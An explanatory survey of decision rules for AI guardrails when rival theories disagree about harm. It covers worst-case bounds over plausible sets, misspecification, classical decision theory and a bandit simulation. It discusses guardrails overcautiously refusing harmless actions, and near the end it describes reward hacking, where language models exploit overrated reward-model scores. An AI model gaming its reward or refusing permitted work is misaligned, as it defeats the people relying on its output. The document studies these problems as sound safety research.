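| Rule | Evidence required | Highest possible chance of wrongly allowing the action |
|---|---|---|
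| Plausibility weighting | None | 100% |
| β-set (β = 0.95) | 2.1 to 1 | 47% |
| α-set (α just under 0.005) | 22 to 1 | 4.5% |
| Weak bound (δ = 0.05) | 133 to 1 | 0.8% |
| Cautious theory | 600 to 1 | 0.2% |

The cautious theory looks safest here only because the dissenting theory's harm probability is 600 times that of the benign theories. If the benign theories gave a probability of 6% instead of 0.1%, 10-to-1 evidence would be enough to allow the action.

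Cohen and Hutter use their β-set to prove a result about events that have never happened before. They imagine a copy of the true theory that makes identical predictions until a particular event occurs, then predicts a reward of zero forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can separate the copy from the original, so the copy keeps a fixed fraction of the original's weight. While the copy is in the β-set, any policy that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose another option or, if every option has a worst-case value of zero, let somebody else decide.

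Let w be the prior of the true theory, and c the copy's prior as a fraction of w. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is then at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

The theorem requires the event to be simple enough for the agent's theories to detect, but the designers don't have to define it or even think of it, which is an advantage over a guardrail that needs a specification of harm. But β must be very high. If w is 10% and c is 1/100, a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee, and a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.99995. The theorem also applies to harmless events, so the agent avoids unprecedented successes as well as unprecedented disasters.

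Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor from its posteriors. It works out how well the mentor would do if both were true, and defers to the mentor if the result beats its own worst-case value by a random margin. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In one of their examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more often. But these performance results hold only in the limit, and they don't show how long it takes to get there. The protection also depends on the mentor, who could cause the event while in charge.

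### A longer list of theories

The α-set's guarantee depends on the true theory's prior, which nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues recommend estimating that prior and setting α a few orders of magnitude below the estimate, but they say they have no general guidance on how to make it.

Adding theories usually leaves less prior weight for the true one, so α has to be smaller. With 1,000 equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005. If α were left at 0.005, the α-set would contain only 200 theories before any evidence came in. The ranking breaks ties arbitrarily, so the true theory could easily be among the 800 left out.

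With the smaller α, each of the 1,000 theories can block an action until the evidence against that theory is about 20 to 1, nearly the same as in the ten-theory case. But an action now has to be acceptable under up to 1,000 theories instead of ten, so refusals become more common.

Unequal priors make this worse. Suppose the prior favours simple theories and the true theory is complicated, with a prior of one in a million. Then α must be below 1 in 20 million, and a simple but false theory that started at 10% can block the action until the evidence against it is about 2.2 million to 1. With readings worth 4 to 1 each, this takes a lead of eleven instead of three. That is a modest increase if the observations bear on the dispute, but if they don't, the false theory can block the action forever. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories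 could fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest a mentor as a possible remedy, because demonstrations of a harmless action are evidence against the theories that predict harm from it.

A mentor can also help when the true theory has a small prior. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. The true theory may have much more weight by then. This works only if the rival theories make different predictions about that period.

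Cohen and colleagues examine the drawback of a small α for an AI system that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory in the α-set assigns to the demonstrator taking it. When the theories disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rare, but the limit in their proof grows a thousandfold for each tenfold decrease in α. In practice, requests can be far rarer than this limit suggests. Their toy example has about half a million theories and an α of 10^−14, so small that the proven limit has more than 40 digits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the system asked for help an average of 487 times per run.

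The theories also have to be countable. If a theory has a setting that can take any value between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives each exact value a probability of zero, and no α is small enough. Cohen and colleagues answer that the list can consist of computer programs, which are countable. An analyst could also divide the range into a grid, but the true value would probably lie between two grid points, leaving the true theory off the list.

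### An event that can be recorded wrongly

The proofs also need a clearly defined harm event. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether harm means that a harmful event occurred or that somebody or something recorded it as having occurred. As long as the records are accurate, the theories make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. If the records are ever wrong, the theory about records will fit the data better, because the data consist of those records.

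Here the worst-case bound has an advantage over choosing the single most plausible theory. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the set while the records are accurate. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory about real harm, the harm probability from that theory can block the first attempt. That protection may not last beyond the first successful attempt, because the false records then count as evidence against the correct theory.

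### When the true theory is missing

The most serious objection is that the true theory may not be on the list, a problem statisticians call *misspecification*. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues require at least one correct causal model among the candidates. They argue that natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. This makes it more plausible that a correct theory is on the list, but it doesn't give that theory much weight, because their prior falls exponentially with description length. They accept that the posterior can be mistaken under misspecification, and leave open whether it identifies the relevant hazards. Cohen and colleagues, whose proofs also assume that the true theory is on the list, say that this assumption is infeasible in many realistic settings.

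With i.i.d. data, a weaker guarantee still holds. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that if the list of theories is finite, the posterior concentrates on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The cautious theory's bound is then eventually at least as high as the harm probability that this theory gives. But KL divergence measures how well a theory predicts the observations, and a theory can predict those well and still be badly wrong about harm.

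Suppose an instrument really gives a positive reading 70% of the time, and an action really has a 50% chance of causing harm. There are only two theories on the list, with equal priors:

| | Positive reading | Harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (not on the list) | 70% | 50% |
| Theory A | 75% | 0.1% |
| Theory B | 60% | 60% |

Theory A fits the readings slightly better than Theory B. After about 240 readings, the evidence is typically strong enough to remove Theory B from an α-set built for a 95% guarantee. The worst-case bound then falls to 0.1%, one five-hundredth of the true probability. More data makes this removal more likely, and plausibility weighting eventually gives the same low estimate.

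The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example equivalent to tossing a fair coin when one theory makes it biased towards heads and the other makes it equally biased towards tails. If the biases are 60% and 40%, ten more heads than tails is evidence of about 58 to 1 for the first theory, and a later lead of ten tails is equally strong evidence for the second. Each theory comes close to certainty infinitely often. If only one of them predicted harm from some action, a guardrail could keep switching between allowing and refusing it, although nothing in the world had changed. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) studies this situation more generally and finds that the posterior converges quickly on the set of theories closest to the truth, but settles on one of them only under further conditions.

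When an agent's actions affect its data, they also affect which theory fits that data best. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models AI systems that act on their best-fitting theory and then learn from the results. A false theory can survive because it recommends actions whose results it predicts well. For example, a system that wrongly believes an action is harmful might never take it and so never discover the mistake.

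Some protection remains if the list contains a good approximation to the truth. Suppose the probability this theory gives to the whole record of observations is never more than K times lower than the true probability. The argument from Ville's inequality then still keeps the approximation in the set, provided α is made K times smaller. The worst-case bound covers the true harm if the approximation's estimate of harm is also at least as high as the true value. But small errors accumulate. Theory A is wrong by only five percentage points about each reading, yet after 1,000 readings the probability it gives to the record is typically 600 times lower than the true one, and the K required grows without limit as more readings arrive.

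A common fix is to learn more slowly. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes raising the likelihood to a power below 1, called the *learning rate*, which widens the posterior. With a learning rate of one half, removing the dissenter from the ten-theory α-set requires evidence of about 490 to 1 instead of 22 to 1. This protects against overconfidence, but it only postpones the error in the two-theory example, where Theory B would last for about 480 readings instead of 240.

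*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes an alternative to posteriors that concentrate on the single best-scoring theory. It shows that its method predicts about as well as that theory or better, even if every theory on the list is wrong. But performance on the observations still determines the weights, so being right about an action nobody has tried does not raise a theory's weight.

Adding copies of theories, as Cohen and Hutter do, addresses that gap more directly. A copy of Theory A that predicts harm from the untried action would fit the readings just as well as Theory A, and would keep its share of the weight whether or not Theory A is true. With a low enough cutoff, the worst-case bound would stay high. This would protect the decision-maker against the missing theory, but only by refusing an action without direct evidence about it. The same method would also block many harmless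 actions.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) goes further and uses no weights. It derives limits on what an AI system might do that hold for every causal model in a broad class that is compatible with the system's past behaviour, however implausible, so it needs no prior or cutoff. The paper acknowledges that covering every possibility may be a limitation. For rival theories of harm, it would mean that a theory could block an action until the data completely ruled out that theory.

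## Rules of choice when the weights are in doubt

The proofs show how rarely a worst-case bound fails, but not why anyone should base decisions on one. If every theory has a posterior probability, a decision-maker could use those probabilities as weights and average across the theories. Decision theorists have argued since the 1950s about whether a rational person must have such weights and act on them. Some of the rules they devised for people who don't trust their weights closely resemble the plausible set and its worst-case bound.

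### The case for a single set of weights

The American statistician Leonard Savage made the best-known case for averaging in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He inferred people's probabilities from their choices. If you would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if a certain team wins its match, you presumably think rain is more likely. This inference only works if your choices fit together, so Savage proposed axioms for them. The economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, summarised the main ones in 1961:

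- You can rank all the available actions, and the ranking is transitive.
- If two actions have the same result in some event, that result makes no difference to your choice between them. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*.
- You never choose an action that is worse in some events and better in none.
- The size of a prize doesn't affect which event you would rather stake it on.

Savage's main premise is the sure-thing principle, which sounds hard to deny. It says that if you wouldn't prefer B to A on learning that an event had happened, and wouldn't prefer it on learning that the event hadn't happened, you shouldn't prefer B while you don't know. Savage proved that if your choices satisfy this principle and a few more technical axioms, they must look as if you had a single probability for every event and maximised expected utility. For rival theories of harm, this means weighting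 each theory by its plausibility and including the severity of the harm in the loss.

Savage's theorem is about consistency, so it gives a reason to have weights but doesn't help anyone choose them. Manski (2023), in *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, points out that Savage's probabilities need not have any connection to objective reality. Someone who gives the dissenting theory a weight of 10% and someone who gives it 0.01% can both satisfy every axiom.

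### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg doubted that reasonable people always choose as if they had such weights. He imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You bet on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, choosing first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
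| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II, and IV to III. Both times they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is one third for I and two thirds for IV. But no set of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, preferring I to II means r > b. Preferring IV to III means b + y > r + y, so b > r. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, under which yellow shouldn't affect either choice because it pays the same on both bets in each pair.

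Ellsberg's second example has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the first urn. According to Ellsberg, seeing a sample of one red and one black ball from the unknown urn makes them only slightly less reluctant to bet on that urn.

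Ellsberg put these hypothetical questions to people informally, so their answers are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. He was more interested in how people responded when he showed them the contradiction. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, or said they would. Others thought it over and stood by their choices, including Savage, though Ellsberg admitted he was reluctant to test him again. This doesn't prove that their choices were rational, but it is a problem for an argument that relies on people accepting the axioms on reflection.

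Ellsberg called the missing factor *ambiguity*, which depends on the amount, reliability and agreement of the information behind a probability. An action that all ten theories give a 6.09% chance of harm is like the urn with known contents, while one that nine theories give 0.1% and the tenth gives 60% is like the unknown urn. With equal weights, both actions have a 6.09% chance of harm, so Savage's axioms require the same decision about both if the payoffs are the same, but many people would want to treat them differently.

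A worst-case rule explains Ellsberg's pattern when the worst case is taken over the possible contents of the urn. The lowest chance of winning is then one third for bet I, zero for bet II, one third for bet III and two thirds for bet IV. Somebody who considered only the worst payoff would be indifferent between the four bets, because each can pay $0. A worst-case bound on harm likewise uses the highest probability of harm given by any of the theories, not the worst outcome conceivable.

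### Rules that don't need exact weights

To compare the rules, suppose that acting in the ten-theory example has a benefit of 10 and that harm, if it occurs, subtracts 100. Refusing is worth 0 under every theory, so the break-even probability of harm is 10%, the refusal threshold used so far. Let V(a, t) be the expected value of option a if theory t is true. Acting is worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 under each benign theory and 10 − 60 = −50 under the dissenting theory.

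Abraham Wald's *maximin* rule, from his work on statistical decisions in the 1940s, chooses the option with the highest minimum:

maximise, over options a, the lowest V(a, t) of any theory t

Acting has a minimum of −50 and refusing has 0, so maximin refuses. Leonid Hurwicz's rule, from 1951, mixes the best and worst cases, using a number h between 0 and 1 that represents optimism:

maximise h × (highest V(a, t)) + (1 − h) × (lowest V(a, t))

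In the example, only someone with an h above about 83% would act. The rule still ignores all the theories in between, as Pettigrew complained.

Savage proposed *minimax regret* in 1951, as an interpretation of Wald's idea that he found less pessimistic. The *regret* of an option under a theory is how much worse it does than the best option under the same theory:

minimise, over options a, the highest value of (best V under t − V(a, t))

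Acting has a regret of 50 if the dissenting theory is true, because refusing would have avoided the expected loss. Refusing has a regret of 9.9 if one of the others is true. Minimax regret therefore also requires refusing, but it counts missed benefits as well as harms, so it permits acting in more cases than maximin does. If the harm were valued at 25 instead of 100, acting would have a regret of only 5 and minimax regret would require it, while maximin would still require refusing.

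Oddly, adding a third option can also change which of the first two this rule selects, even when it doesn't select the third. Suppose harm counts as a loss of 25, and the third option is worth 10 if the dissenting theory is true and −10 if it is false. The maximum regret is then 15 for acting, 10 for refusing and about 20 for the new option, so the rule switches from acting to refusing.

Some actions don't have to be all-or-nothing. A health service could give a new drug to some patients and the old one to the rest. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2024), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, give Manski's formula for the minimax-regret share when all that anyone knows about the benefit is an upper and a lower limit, one positive and one negative:

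share = upper limit ÷ (upper limit − lower limit)

With limits of 9.9 and −50, minimax regret would mean treating 9.9/59.9 of people, or 16.5%. The expected regret is then about 8.3 whether the dissenting theory is true or false. Maximin would mean treating nobody and averaging would mean treating everybody, so minimax regret is the only one of the three that spreads the risk.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility* in 1989. It keeps the weights but allows for a whole set of them, W:

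maximise, over options a, the lowest value of Σ w(t) × V(a, t) for any weights w in W

Their axioms drop the sure-thing principle and add a preference for hedging between equally good bets. The rule is ordinary averaging if W contains a single set of weights, and maximin if W contains every possible set, including one that puts all the weight on the dissenting theory. Between these extremes, the decision depends on how high the dissenting theory's weight could be. Acting stops being worthwhile when that weight reaches 16.5%, so a decision-maker who thinks it could be from 5% to 20% does not act.

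Ellsberg's own proposal was similar. He mixed the expected value under the decision-maker's best estimate with the lowest expected value under any reasonable alternative. In the example, the expected value of acting is 3.91 under the best estimate and −50 at its lowest. The mix falls below zero once the lowest value makes up more than 7.3% of it, so a decision-maker who distrusts the weights even slightly would refuse to act.

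In the *smooth model* that Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, the weights stay exact, but bad theories count for more than their weight. The model passes the expected value under each theory through a curve φ before averaging:

maximise Σ w(t) × φ(V(a, t))

The curve gets steeper as the values get lower, and how quickly it does so represents the decision-maker's aversion to ambiguity. Take φ(x) = −e^(−0.05x). Refusing scores −1. A value of 9.9 scores −0.61 and a value of −50 scores −12.2, so acting scores

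0.9 × (−0.61) + 0.1 × (−12.2) = −1.77

and the decision-maker refuses. After the observation that cut the dissenter's weight to 2.7%, acting scores −0.92, which is better than −1, so they would now go ahead. With a straight line for φ, the model is the same as averaging. As the curve bends more sharply, the model approaches maximin over every theory with any weight at all.

The next table shows how large the harm must be for each rule to require refusal, with the benefit still at 10. In the third row, the dissenter's initial weight could be from 5% to 20%, and Bayes' rule updates each possible weight separately.

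| Rule | Before the observation | After the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 17 | 17 |
| Minimax regret | 33 | 33 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 83 | 276 |
| Smooth model | 67 | 107 |
| Plausibility weighting | 164 | 582 |

The rules differ in how they use the weights. Maximin and minimax regret use only the list of theories, so the observation, which removed none of them, doesn't change the choice. The other three rules do respond to the observation, but they need numbers that are hard to justify. Someone who doesn't know whether to give the dissenting theory a weight of 1% or 10% may also not know whether to set the upper limit at 15% or 20%. The smooth model needs both a full set of weights and a curve.

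### Discarding unreliable probabilities first

In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1982) look for a rule that uses evidence to shorten the list of possible weights without treating the remaining ones as exact. They begin with Miss Julie, who is considering bets on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and expects it to be very even. She knows nothing about the players in the second. For the third, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other is hopeless, but not which is which.

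If someone pressed her for a probability, Julie would give each player a 50% chance in all three matches. But she might well be willing to bet only on the first. An orthodox Bayesian would have to say the matches are equally good bets, since the probabilities and stakes are the same.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin represent her beliefs in two parts. The first is the set of all probability distributions that are compatible with what she knows. The second is a measure of each distribution's *epistemic reliability*, which is how well her information supports it. She then decides in two steps:

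1. She discards every distribution whose reliability is below a chosen level.
2. For each option, she finds the lowest expected utility that any remaining distribution gives, and she chooses the option for which this minimum is highest.

Suppose Julie can bet on one player in each of three matches, and each bet wins $15 or loses $10. If the player has a 50% chance of winning, the bet is worth $2.50 on average. In the first match, perhaps only probabilities between 45% and 55% are reliable enough to keep. The lowest of these gives an expected value of 0.45 × $15 − 0.55 × $10, or $1.25, so Julie bets. In the second match, she has no reason to discard any probability from 0% to 100%, so the minimum expected value is a loss of $10. In the third, the reliable distributions are the ones near 0% and near 100%, so the minimum is again close to a $10 loss, and she turns down both the second and third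 bets.

The third match most resembles the problem of rival theories of harm. Julie has two incompatible accounts of the match, and each gives a confident prediction. The 50% is only the average of those predictions, and she knows that the actual chance is far from it.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin use reliability only to decide which distributions to keep. They don't treat it as the probability that a distribution is correct, because Julie could then multiply the two levels of probability together and would be back at 50% for every match. Ellsberg made the same point about ambiguity. If people could express their confidence as relative likelihoods, this would simply change the final probabilities and leave nothing to explain their reluctance.

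The rule includes two older ones as special cases. If only one distribution is reliable enough, the decision-maker maximises expected utility, as Savage recommended. If there is so little information that all distributions are equally reliable, the rule becomes Wald's maximin. The chosen level of reliability reflects the decision-maker's attitude to risk. A bold person sets it high and considers only the best-supported distributions, while a cautious person sets it lower and considers more.

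This rule is the philosophical precedent for using a plausible set with a worst-case bound. The α-set applies the same two steps to posteriors. Because a posterior is a probability, one can prove how often the α-set will exclude the true theory. Reliability can't be interpreted as a probability, so Julie has no comparable way to know how likely she is to discard the correct distribution. But she can use the rule when she has no credible prior, which is when the proofs for the α-set are hardest to apply.

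Both versions have the weakness that a theory's degree of support no longer matters once it passes the cutoff. *On the Rationality of Decisions with Unreliable Probabilities* (2018) discusses several other challenges but argues that a generalised version of the theory is the best approach available. Gärdenfors and Sahlin also meant the theory to describe how people behave. Their follow-up paper, *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983), compared it with experimental evidence on ambiguity and with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles.

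Brian Hill has proposed a rule under which the decision-maker uses a larger set of probabilities when the stakes are higher. The sets are nested. The smallest contains only the decision-maker's best estimates, and they are more confident that the larger ones contain the truth. Whichever set they use, they choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility over that set.

For the theories of harm, the cutoff could be 5% for minor decisions and 1% for major ones. After the new observation, the dissenter's weight of 2.7% would be too small to affect a minor decision but large enough to block a major one. Many people seem to reason this way, acting on a hunch when choosing a restaurant but wanting firmer grounds before choosing a surgeon.

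A risk-neutral Bayesian would make the same decision if the benefit and the harm were both a hundred times as large. Under Hill's rule, the decision can change because the larger stakes can bring another theory into the set. That could give people a reason to divide a large project into small ones, each with stakes low enough to exclude a theory that would count against the project. Anyone using the rule would need to define what counts as one decision and apply that definition consistently.

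### Keeping the status quo whatever the data show

The standard objection to worst-case rules is that following them means never doing anything new. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a version of this for a policy-maker choosing between a new policy and the status quo, when even a very large sample may not be enough to tell which is better. Their running example is a government that has trial results from other countries but none from its own. A maximin policy-maker who compares plans before seeing the data will keep the status quo whatever the data turn out to be (Theorem 2).

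The theorem has one main condition. Consider the worst that can happen under the status quo. It must be at least as bad in the situations where the status quo is the right choice as in those where it isn't. The proof is then short:

- In a situation where the status quo is right, no plan can do better than keeping it.
- So no plan's worst case can be better than the worst case of the status quo in those situations.
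- By the condition, this is also the worst case of the status quo overall, so always keeping it is a maximin plan.

Refusing the action in the ten-theory example is worth 0 under every theory, so the condition holds. The instrument from the earlier example gives readings that favour one side or the other by 4 to 1. A sensible plan would be to keep taking readings and act once those that favour the benign theories are three ahead. If one of the benign theories is true, this will practically always happen, and acting is worth 9.9. If the dissenting theory is true, the 1 in 64 chance of being misled gives the plan an expected value of −50/64, or about −0.78. Maximin rejects the plan because −0.78 is less than 0. No amount of extra testing would help, because a small chance of being misled always remains.

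Minimax regret handles this much better. The plan's maximum regret is about 0.78, not counting the cost of the readings, compared with 9.9 for never acting. But if the data leave a wide enough range of possible effects, Montiel Olea and colleagues find infinitely many minimax-regret rules, which can recommend different policies from the same data. They also show that, in their setting, no plan does at least as well as another in every situation and better in some (Theorem 1), so a further principle is needed to rule out ignoring all the data.

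Applying the worst case only to a plausible set of theories can avoid this problem, because evidence can remove theories from the set. The decision-maker will act once evidence has removed the theory that counted against acting. The objection therefore applies to maximin over a fixed list, and much less to the rule of Gärdenfors and Sahlin or to an α-set, unless the theories always remain equally plausible.

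### When refusing is also harmful

The status quo result also depends on the status quo being safe enough. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) gives the example of a patient at risk of illness, whose doctor can either monitor them or treat them aggressively. Monitoring may let the illness develop, and treatment may have serious side effects. Manski sees the same problem in climate policy, where cutting emissions too slowly or too fast can be costly. A decision-maker cannot avoid all harm in either case by declining to act.

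Maximin can take this into account if it is applied to both options. Suppose that one of the nine benign theories now predicts that refusing the action will cause a harm of 80, perhaps because the action would have prevented an epidemic. The worst case is then −80 for refusing and −50 for acting, so maximin favors acting. Minimax regret also switches to acting, since the maximum regret is now 89.9 for refusing and 50 for acting.

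A refusal threshold can't make this comparison because it applies only to harm from acting. The worst-case bound on that harm is still 60%, far above the 10% threshold, so the decision-maker would refuse and risk the larger loss. Such a rule is reasonable when there is a safe default. Otherwise, each option needs its own estimate of harm.

Comparing both options doesn't guarantee a useful answer, however. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when the two treatments are equally unknown at the start, typically every rule is a maximin rule. Each rule could lead to the worst possible result, so the worst case doesn't distinguish between the rules.

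### Changing plans and refusing information

Letting theories drop out of the plausible set can also cause *dynamic inconsistency*, where a person's later choice contradicts their earlier plan. In the example with the readings, a decision-maker who considers all ten theories in advance prefers never acting to the plan worth −0.78. But if the readings come in anyway and favour the benign theories, the dissenting theory leaves the set and the same person acts. If they foresee this, they should be willing to accept a loss of up to 0.78 in advance to avoid seeing the readings.

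The same problem arises in Ellsberg's urn even when nobody uses a cutoff to discard probabilities. Someone who compares bets by their lowest possible chance of winning prefers bet IV (black or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow), because bet IV wins two thirds of the time whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. Before committing to a bet, they learn whether the ball drawn is yellow. Both bets win if it is, so they only have to choose between red and black if it isn't.

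Once they know that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red is 30 divided by 30 plus the number of black balls. That is at least one third, while the chance of black could be zero, so they now prefer red and switch to bet III. Their original plan guaranteed a two-thirds chance of winning, but after the switch they are guaranteed only one third. With a prize of $100, they would pay up to about $33 not to learn whether the ball was yellow. A Bayesian with a single set of weights never has a reason to pay to avoid information, because free information can't lower the expected value of a decision.

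One reply is that people should make a plan and stick to it. That would solve the problem in the urn example, but it requires them to make a choice that no longer looks best when the time comes. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed instead requiring a set of probabilities for which plans and later choices always agree. In this example, the set would have to combine the lowest possible chance of yellow with the highest possible chance of red among the other balls. The decision-maker would then be consistent, but the set would include an urn in which all 90 balls are red, although everyone knows that exactly 30 are.

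This matters less when all the evidence is in and there is a single choice to make, because there is no earlier plan to contradict. The problem is more serious for an organisation that designs tests, collects results and approves actions over many years. A worst-case rule could give it a reason not to run a free test.

### One estimate from several research designs

The same dispute between averages and worst cases arises when researchers have to report a single number. Vilfort (2026), in *Headline Estimation with Multiple Research Designs*, considers a study that estimates an effect using several designs. Exactly one design is valid, but nobody knows which. This is the committee problem with estimates in place of harm probabilities. By default, Vilfort also assumes that the estimates don't affect how likely each design is to be valid.

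The size of an error depends on how precise the valid design is, so Vilfort measures the distance between the reported number and each estimate in standard errors. The method considers a set of possible weights for the designs and chooses the number with the lowest expected squared distance under the least favourable weights. If any weights are possible, this is the number whose greatest distance from any estimate is smallest. It can be found by widening an interval around each estimate, by the same number of standard errors, until all the intervals first share a point.

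One of Vilfort's examples is a study of Chinese courts that began to broadcast their proceedings online. The study used two designs to estimate how much this narrowed the gap between female and male plaintiffs' chances of winning. For a 10-percentage-point rise in broadcasting, one design gives a narrowing of 0.394 percentage points and the other 0.726. The worst-case method gives 0.493, while the usual average, which weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, would be about 0.445. The intervals around the two estimates meet only when each extends 3.89 standard errors either side, well beyond the 1.96 of an ordinary 95% interval. Both designs indicate that broadcasting narrows the gap, but they don't support any one figure for how much.

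Researchers who have some trust in their weights can use a mix of the average and the worst case, similar to Ellsberg's. Vilfort proves that as the share of the worst case rises from 0 to 100%, the reported number moves steadily from the weighted average to the worst-case figure. Researchers can also specify that a favoured design is, for example, at least twice as likely to be valid as any other. Vilfort acknowledges that without such limits, one outlying estimate can have as much influence as a cluster of estimates that agree.

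The unrestricted method would give a harm probability of about 30% for the ten theories with equal standard errors, halfway between 0.1% and 60%. It would give the same number if there were a hundred benign theories instead of nine. The worst-case bound is 60% because it protects only against underestimating the harm, whereas an estimate can be too high or too low. The 30% estimate would be a poor substitute for the bound, since it is half the true figure if the dissenting theory is right.

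## Simulations and trained models: average against worst case

Researchers have compared worst-case bounds with averages in simulations and using trained AI models, because the proofs don't show how often a bound would block a harmless action or how much safer it would be than an average. Both depend on the theories, the actions and the settings.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a ten-armed *bandit* that can explode. A bandit is a standard problem in machine learning, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown average payouts and learns about them from the results.

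Each arm has a random set of features, drawn from ten possible ones, which the player can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Since each feature is either on the list or off it, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists, and each one is a theory. The computer picks the true list at random for each episode, and the player starts with a prior of 1/1,024 for every list.

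An episode lasts up to 25 steps. The player is a simple program that picks arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each payout. If a payout exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the best arm's expected average reward, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous, imitating a conflict between profit and safety.

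The limit is about 4.1. An arm with two paying features then has a 1.7% chance of exploding each time, rising to 13% with three and 45% with four.

Before each step, a guardrail rules out every arm whose estimated harm probability is above the refusal threshold. If it rules out all ten, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, which used different estimates:

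- the average prediction, with posteriors as weights
- the worst-case bound over the α-set
- the harm probability given by the cautious theory, although the proof for this bound assumes i.i.d. observations and distinct theories, and neither assumption holds here
- the harm probability given by the true theory, which no real guardrail could know

With a 10% threshold, many episodes ended in an explosion even when the guardrail was given the true theory. Playing an arm with two features that add reward carries a risk well below 10% each time, but the risk of an explosion over 25 plays is 35%. At strict thresholds there were almost no explosions.

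The guardrail that used the average prediction allowed no explosions at strict thresholds and many at loose ones. The player generally earned less with it than with the guardrail that used the true theory.

The worst-case bound's performance depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail ruled out almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward, even at loose thresholds. When α was close to 1, it ruled out few arms and explosions were common. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a 10% threshold and a high α, early explosions began to lose more reward than the risky arms added. At intermediate values of α, the bound performed much like the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The cautious theory was about as restrictive as the worst-case bound with a low α.

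Much of this follows from the size of the plausible set. An α of 0.1 leaves only ten of the 1,024 tied theories in the set at the start, and the true one has about a 1% chance of being among them. With this many theories, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and α must be below 0.00005 for a 95% guarantee.

But with an α that small, the set starts with every theory on the list, so for any arm it includes a theory under which all of that arm's features yield reward. At a 10% threshold, the guardrail therefore starts by ruling out every arm with three or more features. In about 57% of episodes, all ten arms have at least three features, so the episode ends before the player acts.

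With a lower threshold, the average rule can make the same initial decisions as the worst-case rule. At a 1% threshold, it also begins by ruling out every arm with three or more features, because an arm with three has an average harm probability of 2.3%. Comparing the two rules only at the same threshold would therefore be a mistake.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the worst-case bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. In this test, the player chose arms at random, with no refusals or explosions. At larger values of α, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low.

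The experiment gives a good idea of how much caution can reduce reward and how sensitive the bound is to α. But it is a favourable test for both rules, because the true theory is always on the list. It is especially favourable for averaging, because the prior matches how the computer picks the true theory, so the weights are calibrated. The main reason to prefer a worst-case bound is doubt about the weights, which this experiment leaves out.

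### Averages and minimums of reward models

With trained models, nobody can list all the theories or calculate exact posteriors. Most of the evidence comes from *reward models*, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers. Developers train them on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They then use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

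A reward model's score only estimates what people want. If a model is optimised far enough against that score, the highest scores tend to go to answers the reward model overrates, and scores keep rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*.

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task, and its members can resemble rival theories. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes. Models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But two models with different initial training disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. High scores are good here, so the worst-case bound corresponds to the lowest score that any member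 gives.

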